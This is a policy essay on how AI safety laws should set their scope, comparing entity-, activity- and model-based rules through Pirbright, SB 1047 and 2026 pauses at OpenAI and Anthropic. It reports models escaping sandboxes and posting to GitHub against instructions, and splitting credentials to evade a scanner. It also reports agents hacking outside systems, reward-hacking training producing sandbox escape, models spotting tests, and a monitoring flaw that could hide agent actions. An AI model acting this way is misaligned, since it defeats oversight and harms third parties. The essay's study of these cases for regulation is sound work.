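# Regulating the organisation or the dangerous activity: the problem of scope in governing dual-use AI research

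## What a safety rule can attach to

The scope of a safety law is the range of people, things and activities it covers. Scope is difficult to set in artificial intelligence because much of the work is dual-use research, which has a legitimate purpose but could also cause serious harm through its results or methods. A lawmaker who wants to make such research safer has two broad options. An entity-based rule applies to an organisation because of characteristics such as its size or spending. An activity-based rule applies to a specified kind of work, whoever does it. The choice matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They do a great deal of harmless work alongside the risky work, and some of the risk arises before they sell anything.

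The same problem arose earlier in biology. In 2007 the only UK facilities authorised to work with live foot-and-mouth virus, which causes a highly contagious disease of cattle, sheep and pigs, were on a single site at Pirbright, in the south of England. Merial Animal Health, a company, grew the virus in 6,000-litre batches to make vaccine. The Institute for Animal Health, a publicly funded research body, used small amounts in experiments. In August the disease broke out on two nearby farms. Spratt (2007), in *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus*, had very little doubt that the virus came from one of the two facilities, and thought it most likely escaped through a leaking drain they shared. According to the Health and Safety Executive's *Foot and Mouth outbreak in Surrey* (2007), a news release from Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the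 virus probably seeped into the soil and was then carried by construction vehicles along a road past the first farm.

Parliament could have tried to make Merial's work safer in five ways. It could have set standards for everything that went on in the laboratory. It could have regulated the process of growing the virus in bulk. It could have regulated the virus itself, so that duties applied wherever it went, including down the drain. It could have regulated the vaccine, and let Merial sell only batches that passed a test. Or it could have regulated only the vaccine's use, by telling farmers and vets when they were allowed to use it. The same five options exist for regulating a company that builds AI models.

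| The rule attaches to | At the vaccine maker | At an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation | Merial, whatever it is doing | The developer, whatever it is doing |
| A kind of work | Growing the virus in bulk | Training a model, or testing its ability to hack |
| The dangerous thing | The virus | The model |
| The product on sale | The vaccine | The model or service that customers can buy |
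| A use | Injecting cattle | Screening job applicants with the model |

Lawmakers and scholars have tried most of these for AI. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) favours regulating the organisation, and its sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the past calendar year or plans to in the current one. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, attached its rules to the model. HB 1709, a Texas bill of 2025, attached them to the use of AI in decisions about things such as jobs, credit and health care. None of the three attaches rules to a kind of research, unlike the British law that applied at Pirbright, which required a licence for anyone working with foot-and-mouth virus.

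### Trigger, duty and enforcement

People who argue about scope tend to conflate three parts of a rule that can attach to different things. The trigger is the fact that brings someone under the rule. The object of the duty is what that person must make safe. The enforcement event is what must happen before the authorities can act, which might be a missed report, a release or an injury.

A person who calls a law "entity-based" may be describing only what triggers it. The $1 billion proposal is triggered by a company's spending, but the lightest duties that Ball and Ramakrishnan would attach to it concern activities. The company would have to disclose salient features of its riskiest work, such as training, safety testing and high-stakes use of its own models in-house. A firm spending $1.1 billion would have to report on its training runs but presumably not on its payroll software, while a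 firm spending $900 million would have no duties under this rule, even if it did exactly the same work. Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe the reverse arrangement, in which a single large model brings in the developer and the duties then cover all of the developer's risky conduct.

The event that triggers enforcement gets less attention than it deserves. In 2025, members of the US Congress introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that directs evaluations at dangers such as a system escaping human control. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) interpret the bill as applying enforcement only once a company releases a system externally. On that reading, a company that kept the same system in-house would face no enforcement, however capable the system was.

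Most triggers compare a number with a threshold. American law gives extra scrutiny to banks with $250 billion or more in assets, and EU law to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For AI, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sorts possible triggers into properties of the developer, the cost of building the model, properties of the model (such as its score on a hacking test) and its impact on the public. The report notes that these numbers become available at different times. A developer can estimate the cost of training before it starts, but learns what the model can do only after building it, and how it affects the public only after people use it. A duty to take care during training therefore cannot sensibly depend on the number of users.

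Wherever a threshold is set, it will cover some harmless work (over-inclusion) or miss some dangerous work (under-inclusion). Ball and Ramakrishnan, who opposed the Texas bill's approach, thought the bill might have required a small business to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. As an example of under-inclusion, they point to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from September 2024 that outperformed many larger models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that the EU's AI Act has both faults. Over-inclusion matters more when the rule imposes a heavier duty. A broad rule that requires only a short annual form does little harm, but an equally broad licence requirement could stop a good deal of useful research.

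### How developers make and use a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of developing a general-purpose model. Developers first collect and clean data. In pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, while an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Most AI thresholds so far are based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute is measured in FLOP, and SB 1047 set its threshold at 10²⁶.

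Post-training refines the model. One important method is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. Developers alternate training with evaluation, which tests what the model can do and how it behaves. They then combine the model with other software, such as a chat window, content filters or web access, to form an AI system. An AI agent is a system that can use tools and pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision.

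After that, the developer can use the system for real work inside the company without releasing it to outsiders, which is called internal deployment. The developer can also release the model, either by giving outsiders controlled access or by publishing the weights, which it cannot later recall. The corresponding term for release in EU law is "placing on the market".

The definition of internal deployment is not settled. The usual definition covers only models that outsiders cannot access. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, drop that condition and count any model that does privileged tasks within the lab, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure. The usual definition excludes a model that is on sale to the public and also writes its maker's training code, though such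 a model may still be able to damage the next one.

The stages also overlap. Anthropic, a frontier developer, reported that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". Anyone drafting a rule that applies only after development ends would have to decide how much of that period counted as development.

### Harm before anything is on sale

Some dangers during training have little to do with how the model behaves. A foreign government could steal the weights or the algorithmic secrets behind them, and an employee could sabotage safety systems. Other dangers, such as deception, do concern behaviour. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that if models develop a tendency to deceive, it would probably arise during training, when the developer finds it hardest to tell what the model is like. They concede that the experimental evidence for such deception was preliminary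 and contested when they wrote.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in the tests, so evaluations meant to catch these problems could miss a dangerous ability. An evaluation can also be hazardous. To learn whether an agent can break into computers, testers have to let it try, and safety then depends on containment, much as it depended on the drain at Pirbright. This ability is dual-use, because an agent that finds flaws in software can help the owner fix them or help a thief break in. In one competition, an agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities present in real software.

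Internal deployment creates more ways for a model to cause harm, because companies often give their own staff versions with fewer safeguards and more access. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" models that comply with any request, and internal systems that can read private code, change experimental code and launch training runs. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a model in that position were misaligned (pursuing aims its developer did not intend) or under an intruder's control, it could skew safety research, plant weaknesses in code or corrupt its successor's training data. A company could also use a model to trade on the financial markets, and people outside the company could lose money even if no customer had ever used the model.

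These papers mostly reason about what could go wrong. Their firmest evidence is about safeguards. David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. This suggests that a developer's own checks can miss things an outsider finds fairly quickly, though it doesn't show how often harm results.

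Kwon and Casper trace the gap in many AI rules to product law, which assumes that products are developed before they are deployed, that the risk lies in how customers use them, and that duties should begin when they enter the market. These assumptions are roughly right for a toaster, but a rule based on them reaches an AI developer only at the end of the stages just described.

### Rules in advance and liability afterwards

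Lawmakers can act before harm or after it. The strictest rule that applies before harm is approval regulation. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses American aviation, medicines and nuclear power as models for it. An aircraft maker, for example, needs one certificate for a design and another to manufacture copies of it. Under a similar scheme for AI, developers would present a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that a model will be safe to release, before they begin to develop it. Duties to publish a safety plan or report on risks are much lighter, but they also apply whether or not anyone is harmed.

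Under liability rules, nobody needs permission to start, but those who cause harm through carelessness may have to pay for it. American developers already owe a duty of reasonable care under general tort law, which compensates people for wrongful injury. A law can combine liability with requirements set in advance. SB 1047 would have required safety plans beforehand and let California's attorney general sue for damages afterwards.

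Liability is attractive as an answer to the problem of scope because nobody has to list the dangerous kinds of work in advance. A court looks at what happened, but somebody has to be able to prove it, and that was very hard at Pirbright. The outbreak virus differed from Merial's stock at five positions in its genetic sequence and from the Institute's at six, a gap too small for Spratt to identify the source with confidence. The minister, Hilary Benn, said that responsibility for the pipe from Merial had been in dispute for many years and might need settling "by legal means", according to Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published*. Harm from a model that its developer never released could be even harder to trace, because outsiders may not know that the model exists.

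### Three questions for any rule

For any safety rule, whether it works in advance or afterwards, one can ask what it attaches to, who draws the line between covered and uncovered work, and what escapes it. A legislature may draw the line in the statute, leave it to a regulator, or in effect leave it to the company. Bommasani and colleagues, citing an earlier AI policy in New York, warn that a rule can fail when each company alone decides whether it falls within scope, because many may decide that they do not.

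At Pirbright the main rule attached to work with the virus. The Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs, the ministry that granted the licences, set the rule's scope, and its inspectors sensibly counted the drain as part of the high-security containment. The ministry also funded about 65% of the Institute's work, which Spratt thought people could see as a conflict of interest. The rule did not capture the upkeep of the drain, which Merial and the Institute shared. Merial's site director accepted that live virus was probably entering the pipe, while the Institute's safety officer apparently did not know it. Both organisations and the ministry had discussed replacing the old pipes for several years, but nobody had found the money.

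## How OpenAI and Anthropic defined risky work in their 2026 pauses

At Pirbright a ministry decided which work needed a licence. In 2026 two frontier developers, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), had to make a similar decision about their own research, mostly in a hurry and after something had gone wrong. Each stopped some of its work and continued the rest, so each had to say which part was too risky to continue. Their choices are a good test of activity-based rules because the companies knew what their staff and models were doing in far more detail than a legislature could. If they had trouble separating dangerous work from harmless work, a legislature would probably have more.

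### What each company stopped

OpenAI's first pause covered a single model, which it had trained to work unaided for very long periods and which had disproved a conjecture in geometry. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff were using the model inside the company, in a limited and monitored way, when it started getting round restrictions. In one case it was told to post its results only on Slack, a messaging service, but entrants to the public contest it was working on normally post on GitHub, a code-sharing website. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox (the isolated environment meant to block outside access) and posted on GitHub. In another case it split a login credential in two so that a security scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI paused access, built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging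 one action at a time, and then restored limited access. OpenAI described these events on 20 July, when the model had been back in use for several weeks, but did not say how long the pause had lasted.

The next pauses followed the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into another company's systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Staff then reviewed the workloads one at a time, letting some resume under new controls and holding others back for further changes.

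OpenAI explained these steps on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and disclosed two more. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its "latest models intended for deployment", and it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), though some smaller experimental runs were still waiting on 1 September. In *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI said that these measures were "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

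OpenAI placed separate restrictions on work involving Astra, its unreleased model. On 7 August the company concluded that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Roughly, a model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI then required its strictest security for any work involving Astra. Some training and testing already met the new standard, but on 18 August a significant number of workloads were still on hold until staff could move them to safer environments. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and said its safeguards were now good enough for release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a frontier developer had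 committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking risks. Anthropic had once promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control them, but rolled back that promise in February.

Anthropic's summer pauses had a different cause. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests in an outside partner's environment. The environment had an internet connection because somebody had configured it wrongly. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported another incident from its own testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the response. The company paused external hacking evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly paused internal ones too. It also paused "higher-risk RL environments"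 for those models for several weeks. An RL environment is a set of tasks, with accompanying software and scoring, in which a model practises during reinforcement learning. By 31 August the evaluations and most of the reinforcement learning had resumed. Some environments still needed human review, and others were waiting for a better automated monitor.

OpenAI's broadest pause began on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It covered training, evaluation and inference (the ordinary running of a trained model) "with tool-use (defined broadly)" for the company's most capable models. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October, according to a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It announced the resumption on 23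 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports, and said it had barred internet access in the meantime.

The latest pause is Anthropic's, and the company says no incident prompted it. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He also announced that whenever Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that Amodei recommended a much longer wait, of 60 to 90 days, in the same essay.

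Critics have mostly objected to the length of the wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that dangerous self-improvement might take six more generations of Claude, in which case the rule would add 84 days in total. Amodei defends the six-week delay by arguing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is a lot to give up (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

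### The units they chose

These pauses used at least six ways to separate work that had to stop from work that could continue. An inspector would have to look at something different for each.

| The line depended on | Work that stopped | What an inspector would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| A particular model | Internal use of the long-horizon model | Records of who ran that model |
| A security condition | Astra work outside the stricter environments | How each workload is isolated |
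| The purpose of the training | Reinforcement learning on models "intended for deployment" | The company's release plans |
| The training environment | "Higher-risk" environments at Anthropic | The environments, and how staff rated them |
| A tier of capability | Tool use by OpenAI's "most capable models" | Test results for every model, including unreleased ones |
| The purpose of the research | Using a new Claude model to improve later ones | What each project was for |

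The simplest way to define risky work is to name a model, which works well for a pause of a few weeks. It would work badly in a statute because developers keep making new versions. Some of the training runs that OpenAI held back in August were for future versions of Astra, and someone would have had to decide whether a rule about Astra covered them. Defining the work by capability tier avoids this problem. OpenAI now requires its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations involving tools for models "of Sol capability or higher", which will include models that do not exist yet. Sol is GPT-5.6 Sol, a less capable model than Astra. However, a developer can learn a model's tier only by testing it. OpenAI first suspected that Astra was Critical 25 days before saying that it was, and sensibly tightened its controls while it was still unsure. A law with the same trigger would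 have to specify how much suspicion is enough to require tighter controls.

A model's intended purpose is a much weaker basis for a rule. In its later account of the breach, OpenAI said that the model behind it was one of several research models "not intended for public release". Read literally, a pause on models "intended for deployment" would not have covered that model's training. OpenAI's other measures, such as the stop on runs that could execute code, presumably did, so this was probably not a gap in practice. But a statute that copied only the phrase about deployment would not have covered the model behind the breach. A company can also decide later to sell a model that it trained as an experiment. By 1 September OpenAI was describing its two-week pause as covering "certain frontier training", with no mention of what the models were for.

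The security condition looks more promising. The company only has to decide whether the containment is good enough for the model involved, not whether the research itself is dangerous. A team can also restart a paused project by moving it to a safer environment. The British licence at Pirbright worked in much the same way and had the same weakness, because containment can fail in a way that nobody thought to cover in the conditions. OpenAI spent August hardening its research environments, but a model still got out through a configuration error in September.

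### What an outsider could check

Almost everything known about these pauses comes from the companies. Outsiders can see when a model goes on sale, but not when a training run stops or which environments are labelled "higher-risk". Gina Neff, who directs a technology policy centre at Cambridge, called OpenAI's August announcement "the case for safety by press release", according to tbreak. The analyst Zvi Mowshowitz was "very happy to see this", though he too thought the details and follow-through mattered.

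Anthropic's delay illustrates the difficulty. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pre-training starts. Anthropic also decides for itself when the security work is finished. The article does find some support for the company's account in another of the company's own documents. Anthropic had already told investors in its October share prospectus that it had recently delayed pre-training a new model "for more than a month". A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the author believes that the company did change its schedule. But securities law exists to stop companies misleading investors, and it gives nobody the power to rule that six weeks was too short.

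Outsiders have come closest to checking claims like these in a pilot review at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but that OpenAI accompanied them on site and supplied devices that never left the premises. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. This matters for any pause because a company cannot be sure its agents have stopped if it cannot see what they are doing. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. OpenAI said it had since patched the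 flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations said they had not verified this.

Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, so an outsider may eventually be able to check the 14-day rule. But Anthropic admitted in September that its own pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment as severe as the summer's incidents revealed, so an inspector who saw everything its staff saw might well have approved the same models.

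### Why risky and ordinary work are hard to separate

OpenAI's long-horizon model escaped its sandbox while working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better way to reduce the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step, as training goes on. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other entrants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cite it. The session produced useful AI research on a harmless public benchmark, but it was also a security breach. A reviewer sorting projects by topic beforehand would not have marked it as dangerous.

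Part of the reason is that a single training run produces many abilities. The persistence that let this model solve hard problems also led it to keep looking for a way out when earlier models would have given up. Hacking is similar, since a model must understand code to write it well, and much the same understanding helps it find flaws. A developer could leave out explicit hacking exercises, but it would be hard to remove the ability and keep the model good at programming.

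Anthropic's experiments suggest that dangerous behaviour can also come from training that doesn't look dangerous. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 real RL environments in which it could get a high score by cheating. In simulations, the model then tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and was willing to give advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved nearly as badly. Because these were simulations that Anthropic ran on its own models, they show what such training can do, but not how often it happens in practice. Anthropic picked the environments for their faulty scoring and not for their subject matter, so a rule that listed dangerous subjects could easily miss them.

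Even Anthropic's staff struggled to keep up with these faults. In April the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, and in that time flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as cheating or broken tasks. In some cases human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms.

The same AI agents do both ordinary and sensitive work. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its internal repositories, up from single digits before early 2025, according to Fudan University's summary of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Engineers were merging about eight times as much code per quarter as in the same period of 2024. Anthropic cautions that lines of code do not directly measure productivity, and the share of code that Claude writes does not show who chose what to build.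 METR provided some evidence of the effect in November, when it reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. People are still heavily involved, at least at OpenAI, where agents needed human intervention in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

A rule about "using AI to build better AI" has to separate work on a billing page from work on a training program, even when the same agent does both in one day. That may be feasible because the tasks are so different. Separating capabilities research from safety research is much harder, and Anthropic's 14-day rule depends on it because the rule exempts work on alignment, security and safety. OpenAI found that its long-horizon model got worse at remembering instructions as sessions went on, so it trained the model to remember them better. The training made the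 model safer, because it stayed within its instructions for longer, but also more useful for long projects, and OpenAI itself called what it had trained a "capability". Under a rule like Anthropic's, the company would have to classify this research, and it would have an obvious reason to call it safety.

Testing adds another complication because evaluators have to let models attempt dangerous things, and Anthropic gives them versions with reduced safeguards to do this. All four incidents that Anthropic discusses happened during such tests. An exemption for safety testing would therefore have covered the work that went wrong, but a ban on work with dangerous capabilities would have stopped the tests that reveal those capabilities. During one OpenAI evaluation, Astra found and used two previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI was then able to report to the software's maintainers.

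OpenAI faced this problem again when it wanted to end its September pause. To test whether its defences were good enough, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found flaws that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and restarted training. Judged only as an activity, the exercise was very similar to the incident that had caused the pause, except that OpenAI had planned it and was watching.

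### Whether the companies' lines could become law

Someone who favours activity-based rules could reply that the companies did distinguish risky research from the rest. OpenAI sorted its research workloads one by one after a serious breach, and Anthropic separated the environments it could reopen from those that needed more attention. Both companies kept selling their products throughout. This is good evidence that a company can restrict part of its research without shutting down entirely.

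The pauses are weaker evidence that a legislature could define risky work in the same way. Before the incidents, both companies had decided where the greatest risks lay, and both had missed something important. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal deployment and frontier reinforcement learning, and had not applied it to every run that used tools. Anthropic had spent the spring on a company-wide security effort, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and pausing most new product features. It later concluded that this work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Both companies tightened their controls over the following weeks, and neither had finished by the end of August. A legislature would usually take much longer, though it could let a regulator update the rules.

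A company also interprets its own wording. When OpenAI paused tool use "defined broadly", its employees had little reason to argue that a program was not a tool. Companies under a legal duty would have more reason to argue, especially if the rule was expensive to follow. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors, and a company might save the cost of that computing power if it could describe a run as outside the rule.

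The reply is most convincing for security conditions. A regulator could require any developer with models above a certain tier to isolate runs that execute code written by those models, and inspectors could test the isolation without asking what the research was for. The reply is least convincing for rules based on purpose, because whether they apply depends on how the company describes its own work.

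A different approach is to list the restricted research in advance, much as American policy has done for dangerous kinds of biology experiments. In 2025 the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to stop the race to build superintelligence, drafted an international treaty that does this. The draft limits training compute and restricts research into better training methods, better AI chips, and techniques that would make the treaty harder to enforce, such as training a model across many scattered computers. These categories apply regardless of who does the work or whether they plan to release anything, so a company could not avoid them by calling its model experimental.

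The MIRI list is very broad, and would plausibly cover the learning-rate improvement from the NanoGPT speedrun. For its drafters, this breadth is a minor drawback, because they think the risks might justify slowing or stopping AI progress for decades. It would be a much bigger drawback for a lawmaker who wants AI research to continue more safely. The list is also poorly suited to the accidents of 2026. A hacking test in a badly configured sandbox does not improve training methods or chips, so the research restrictions would not obviously cover it. The draft would prevent such accidents mainly by limiting training, so that companies could not build models that capable.

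## California's SB 1047 and the argument for regulating the company

A legislature that doubts it can list the risky kinds of research can instead regulate the model that the research produces or the company that does the research. California's legislature tried to regulate models in 2024 with SB 1047, and Ball and Ramakrishnan based much of their case for regulating companies on that bill's weaknesses.

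### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener aimed the bill at models more advanced than any that existed when he proposed it. It applied to "covered models", those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis of the June draft, describes duties in two stages. Before training, a developer had to guard the model against theft and misuse, build a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol naming the tests it would use. Before using or releasing the finished model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer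 also had to put reasonable safeguards in place.

SB 1047 would have affected research substantially, even though its rules applied to models. A developer would have known before starting whether the rules applied. It would also have had to report within 72 hours any incident that raised the risk of a critical harm, including one in which a model acted on its own in a way no user had requested. The outright ban was narrower. It would have stopped a developer from selling or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the June draft apparently let the developer keep using that model for in-house research.

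Legislators amended the bill heavily before passing it. The final version required developers to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid critical harms, and it allowed the attorney general to sue if they failed to do so and harm followed.

The developer would have decided, at least at first, whether its model was covered. The June draft based the cost of training on average cloud-computing prices at the start of the run, "as reasonably assessed by the developer". A new state office could have revised the compute threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million cost threshold. The cost threshold answered critics who feared that cheaper computing would bring ordinary companies under the bill, but it also meant that an equally dangerous model would no longer be covered once prices fell far enough. Suppose a run of 10²⁶ operations costs exactly $100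 million, and prices then fall by three-quarters. The same run would cost $25 million, and a developer would have to use four times as much computing before the bill applied.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller specialised ones might be as dangerous or more so, and that it ignored whether a system was being used in a high-risk setting. A legislator who accepted the first objection would look for a better way to identify dangerous models, while one who accepted the second would regulate how models are used.

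### Why a small model weakened the compute threshold

The compute threshold was a reasonable idea in 2023. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains why it appealed to so many governments. Researchers had found "scaling laws", which roughly predict how a model's performance improves as its developer adds computing power and data. Large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of electricity, so a regulator could see who was attempting one and guess how capable the result would be. The rules would apply only to a few rich companies. Nobody had shown that models become dangerous at 10²⁶ operations in particular, and the bill's supporters mostly defended the figure as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

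In the same month as the veto, OpenAI released its o1 models, trained by reinforcement learning to reason through a question before answering. Such models do better on many tasks when given more time to reason, so part of their ability depends on inference compute, the computing power used when a model runs. A threshold based on training compute doesn't count this. Ball and Ramakrishnan use the smaller version, o1-mini, to show what a compute threshold can miss.

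A rough calculation shows how far below the line o1-mini probably was. A Microsoft paper suggested that it had about 100 billion weights, although Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that the figure could be mistaken. Caputo puts the training data of leading models at around 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token:

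6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴

That is about 9% of SB 1047's threshold. The reinforcement learning would add to this, but it would have to add ten times that amount for the bill to cover the model. OpenAI's next small model, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding only a few months later.

This is good evidence that training compute had become a worse guide to ability. But nobody has shown that o1-mini could have caused a catastrophe, so this isn't evidence that SB 1047 would have missed one. Skill at coding matters for hacking, but it is far from enough.

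Training compute is also getting harder to count. Developers used to spend roughly 99% of it on pre-training, but by 2025 outside observers thought that post-training took 10 to 20%. Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that a statute would have to settle. If one model generates practice data for another, does that computing count? If a run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, does the repeated part count twice? If a model keeps learning while customers use it, when does training end? In their hardest case, a covered model discovers a more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train a successor below the threshold. A legislature could answer these questions, but different states might answer them differently, and a company would have reason to favour whichever answer kept its model just under the threshold.

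They also expected the opposite fault, that within a few years the threshold would cover far too many models. This has happened more slowly than they feared. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a federal proposal published two years after the veto by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that only the largest training runs reach 10²⁶ operations. The threshold still picks out the very biggest projects fairly well, but it is much less useful for finding every model that might be dangerous.

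### The case for starting with the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose instead that the law cover a developer based on its spending, and then address the risks of its work as a whole. Some of their main premises are much stronger than others, so they should be assessed separately.

Ball and Ramakrishnan begin with dangers that are not tied to any particular model, such as the theft of algorithmic secrets and sabotage by insiders. A developer might also quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent both. A rule about models would not address any of these dangers. Lawmakers could try to list the dangerous algorithms and regulate them directly, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that publishing the list might reveal the secrets.

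A supporter of SB 1047 could accept this premise and reply that it concerns which duties the law imposes, not what triggers them. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a hybrid law, which they call a possible "sensible, intermediate step", that would cover a developer once it has one very large model. Such a law could also require the company to vet its staff and guard its secrets. The premise therefore supports company-wide duties, but it gives no reason to prefer a spending threshold to a compute threshold.

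Much the same is true of their point about combinations. They imagine a developer with two models, a highly capable agent with no secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model trained on dangerous data about them. Each might pass a safety test alone, but the danger arises when somebody connects them. Dozens of small models working in parallel raise a similar problem. A rule that covers the company's work as a whole is more likely to catch this than one that covers each model separately. But if the agent comes from one firm and the biology model from another, neither firm's regulator would necessarily see the combination.

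Another premise is that a developer would have a reason not to look for dangerous properties, such as a strong tendency to deceive, if it could escape regulation by not finding them. This counts against using such properties as triggers for regulation, despite the appeal of targeting the danger directly. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue this from incentives and offer no case of a company that behaved this way. OpenAI did the opposite when it announced that Astra might be "Critical". But it had written the policy behind that rating and could have rewritten it, so the example is weak evidence of how a company would behave under a legal duty.

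Under a company-based rule, developers still have an incentive to avoid finding dangerous capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest requiring developers to disclose dangerous capabilities they discover, but a developer that discovers none has nothing to disclose. However, because the law covers the company whatever its tests find, it can also require the company to report which tests it ran. A regulator could then notice if an obvious one was missing.

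Their most practical premise is that models change faster than companies. A developer may retrain a model slightly, join it to another, or give it new tools, and under a model-based rule someone has to decide when the modified model counts as a new one. A rule about "Astra" would have faced this difficulty in 2026. Under their proposal, the company would report at regular intervals on everything it is training, storing or deploying, and would also report any major decision it makes between those reports. No one would have to decide whether a modified model is new. This seems to be a real advantage, however the law is triggered.

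But the list of leading companies may be less stable than they assume. They estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier. Caputo argues that if scale stops being the main route to better models, many more companies could produce frontier models by different methods. He was writing in early 2025, when reports of diminishing returns from pre-training were new and disputed. If he is right about the number of companies, a high spending threshold would go out of date for the same reason as a compute threshold.

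### The Texas bill and rules about use

Someone who accepts these criticisms of SB 1047 could conclude that the law should regulate what people do with AI and leave its development alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example of this approach is HB 1709, which Texas legislators seriously considered until mid-March 2025. It would have applied to AI systems that made decisions with a "material impact" on a person's access to things such as jobs, insurance, banking and education. Developers, distributors and business users would have had to write risk management plans and impact assessments.

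The problem was the bill's definition of "decision", which covered any step that could materially affect the outcome, not just the final choice to hire somebody or refuse a loan. Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore thought the bill might reach a job advertisement on social media, and conceivably even a job description drafted with a chatbot. Their example is flawed because it has a small business placing the advertisement, and by their own account the bill exempted users that counted as small businesses. The example works well enough with an employer of 2,000 people, and the definition does look much too broad.

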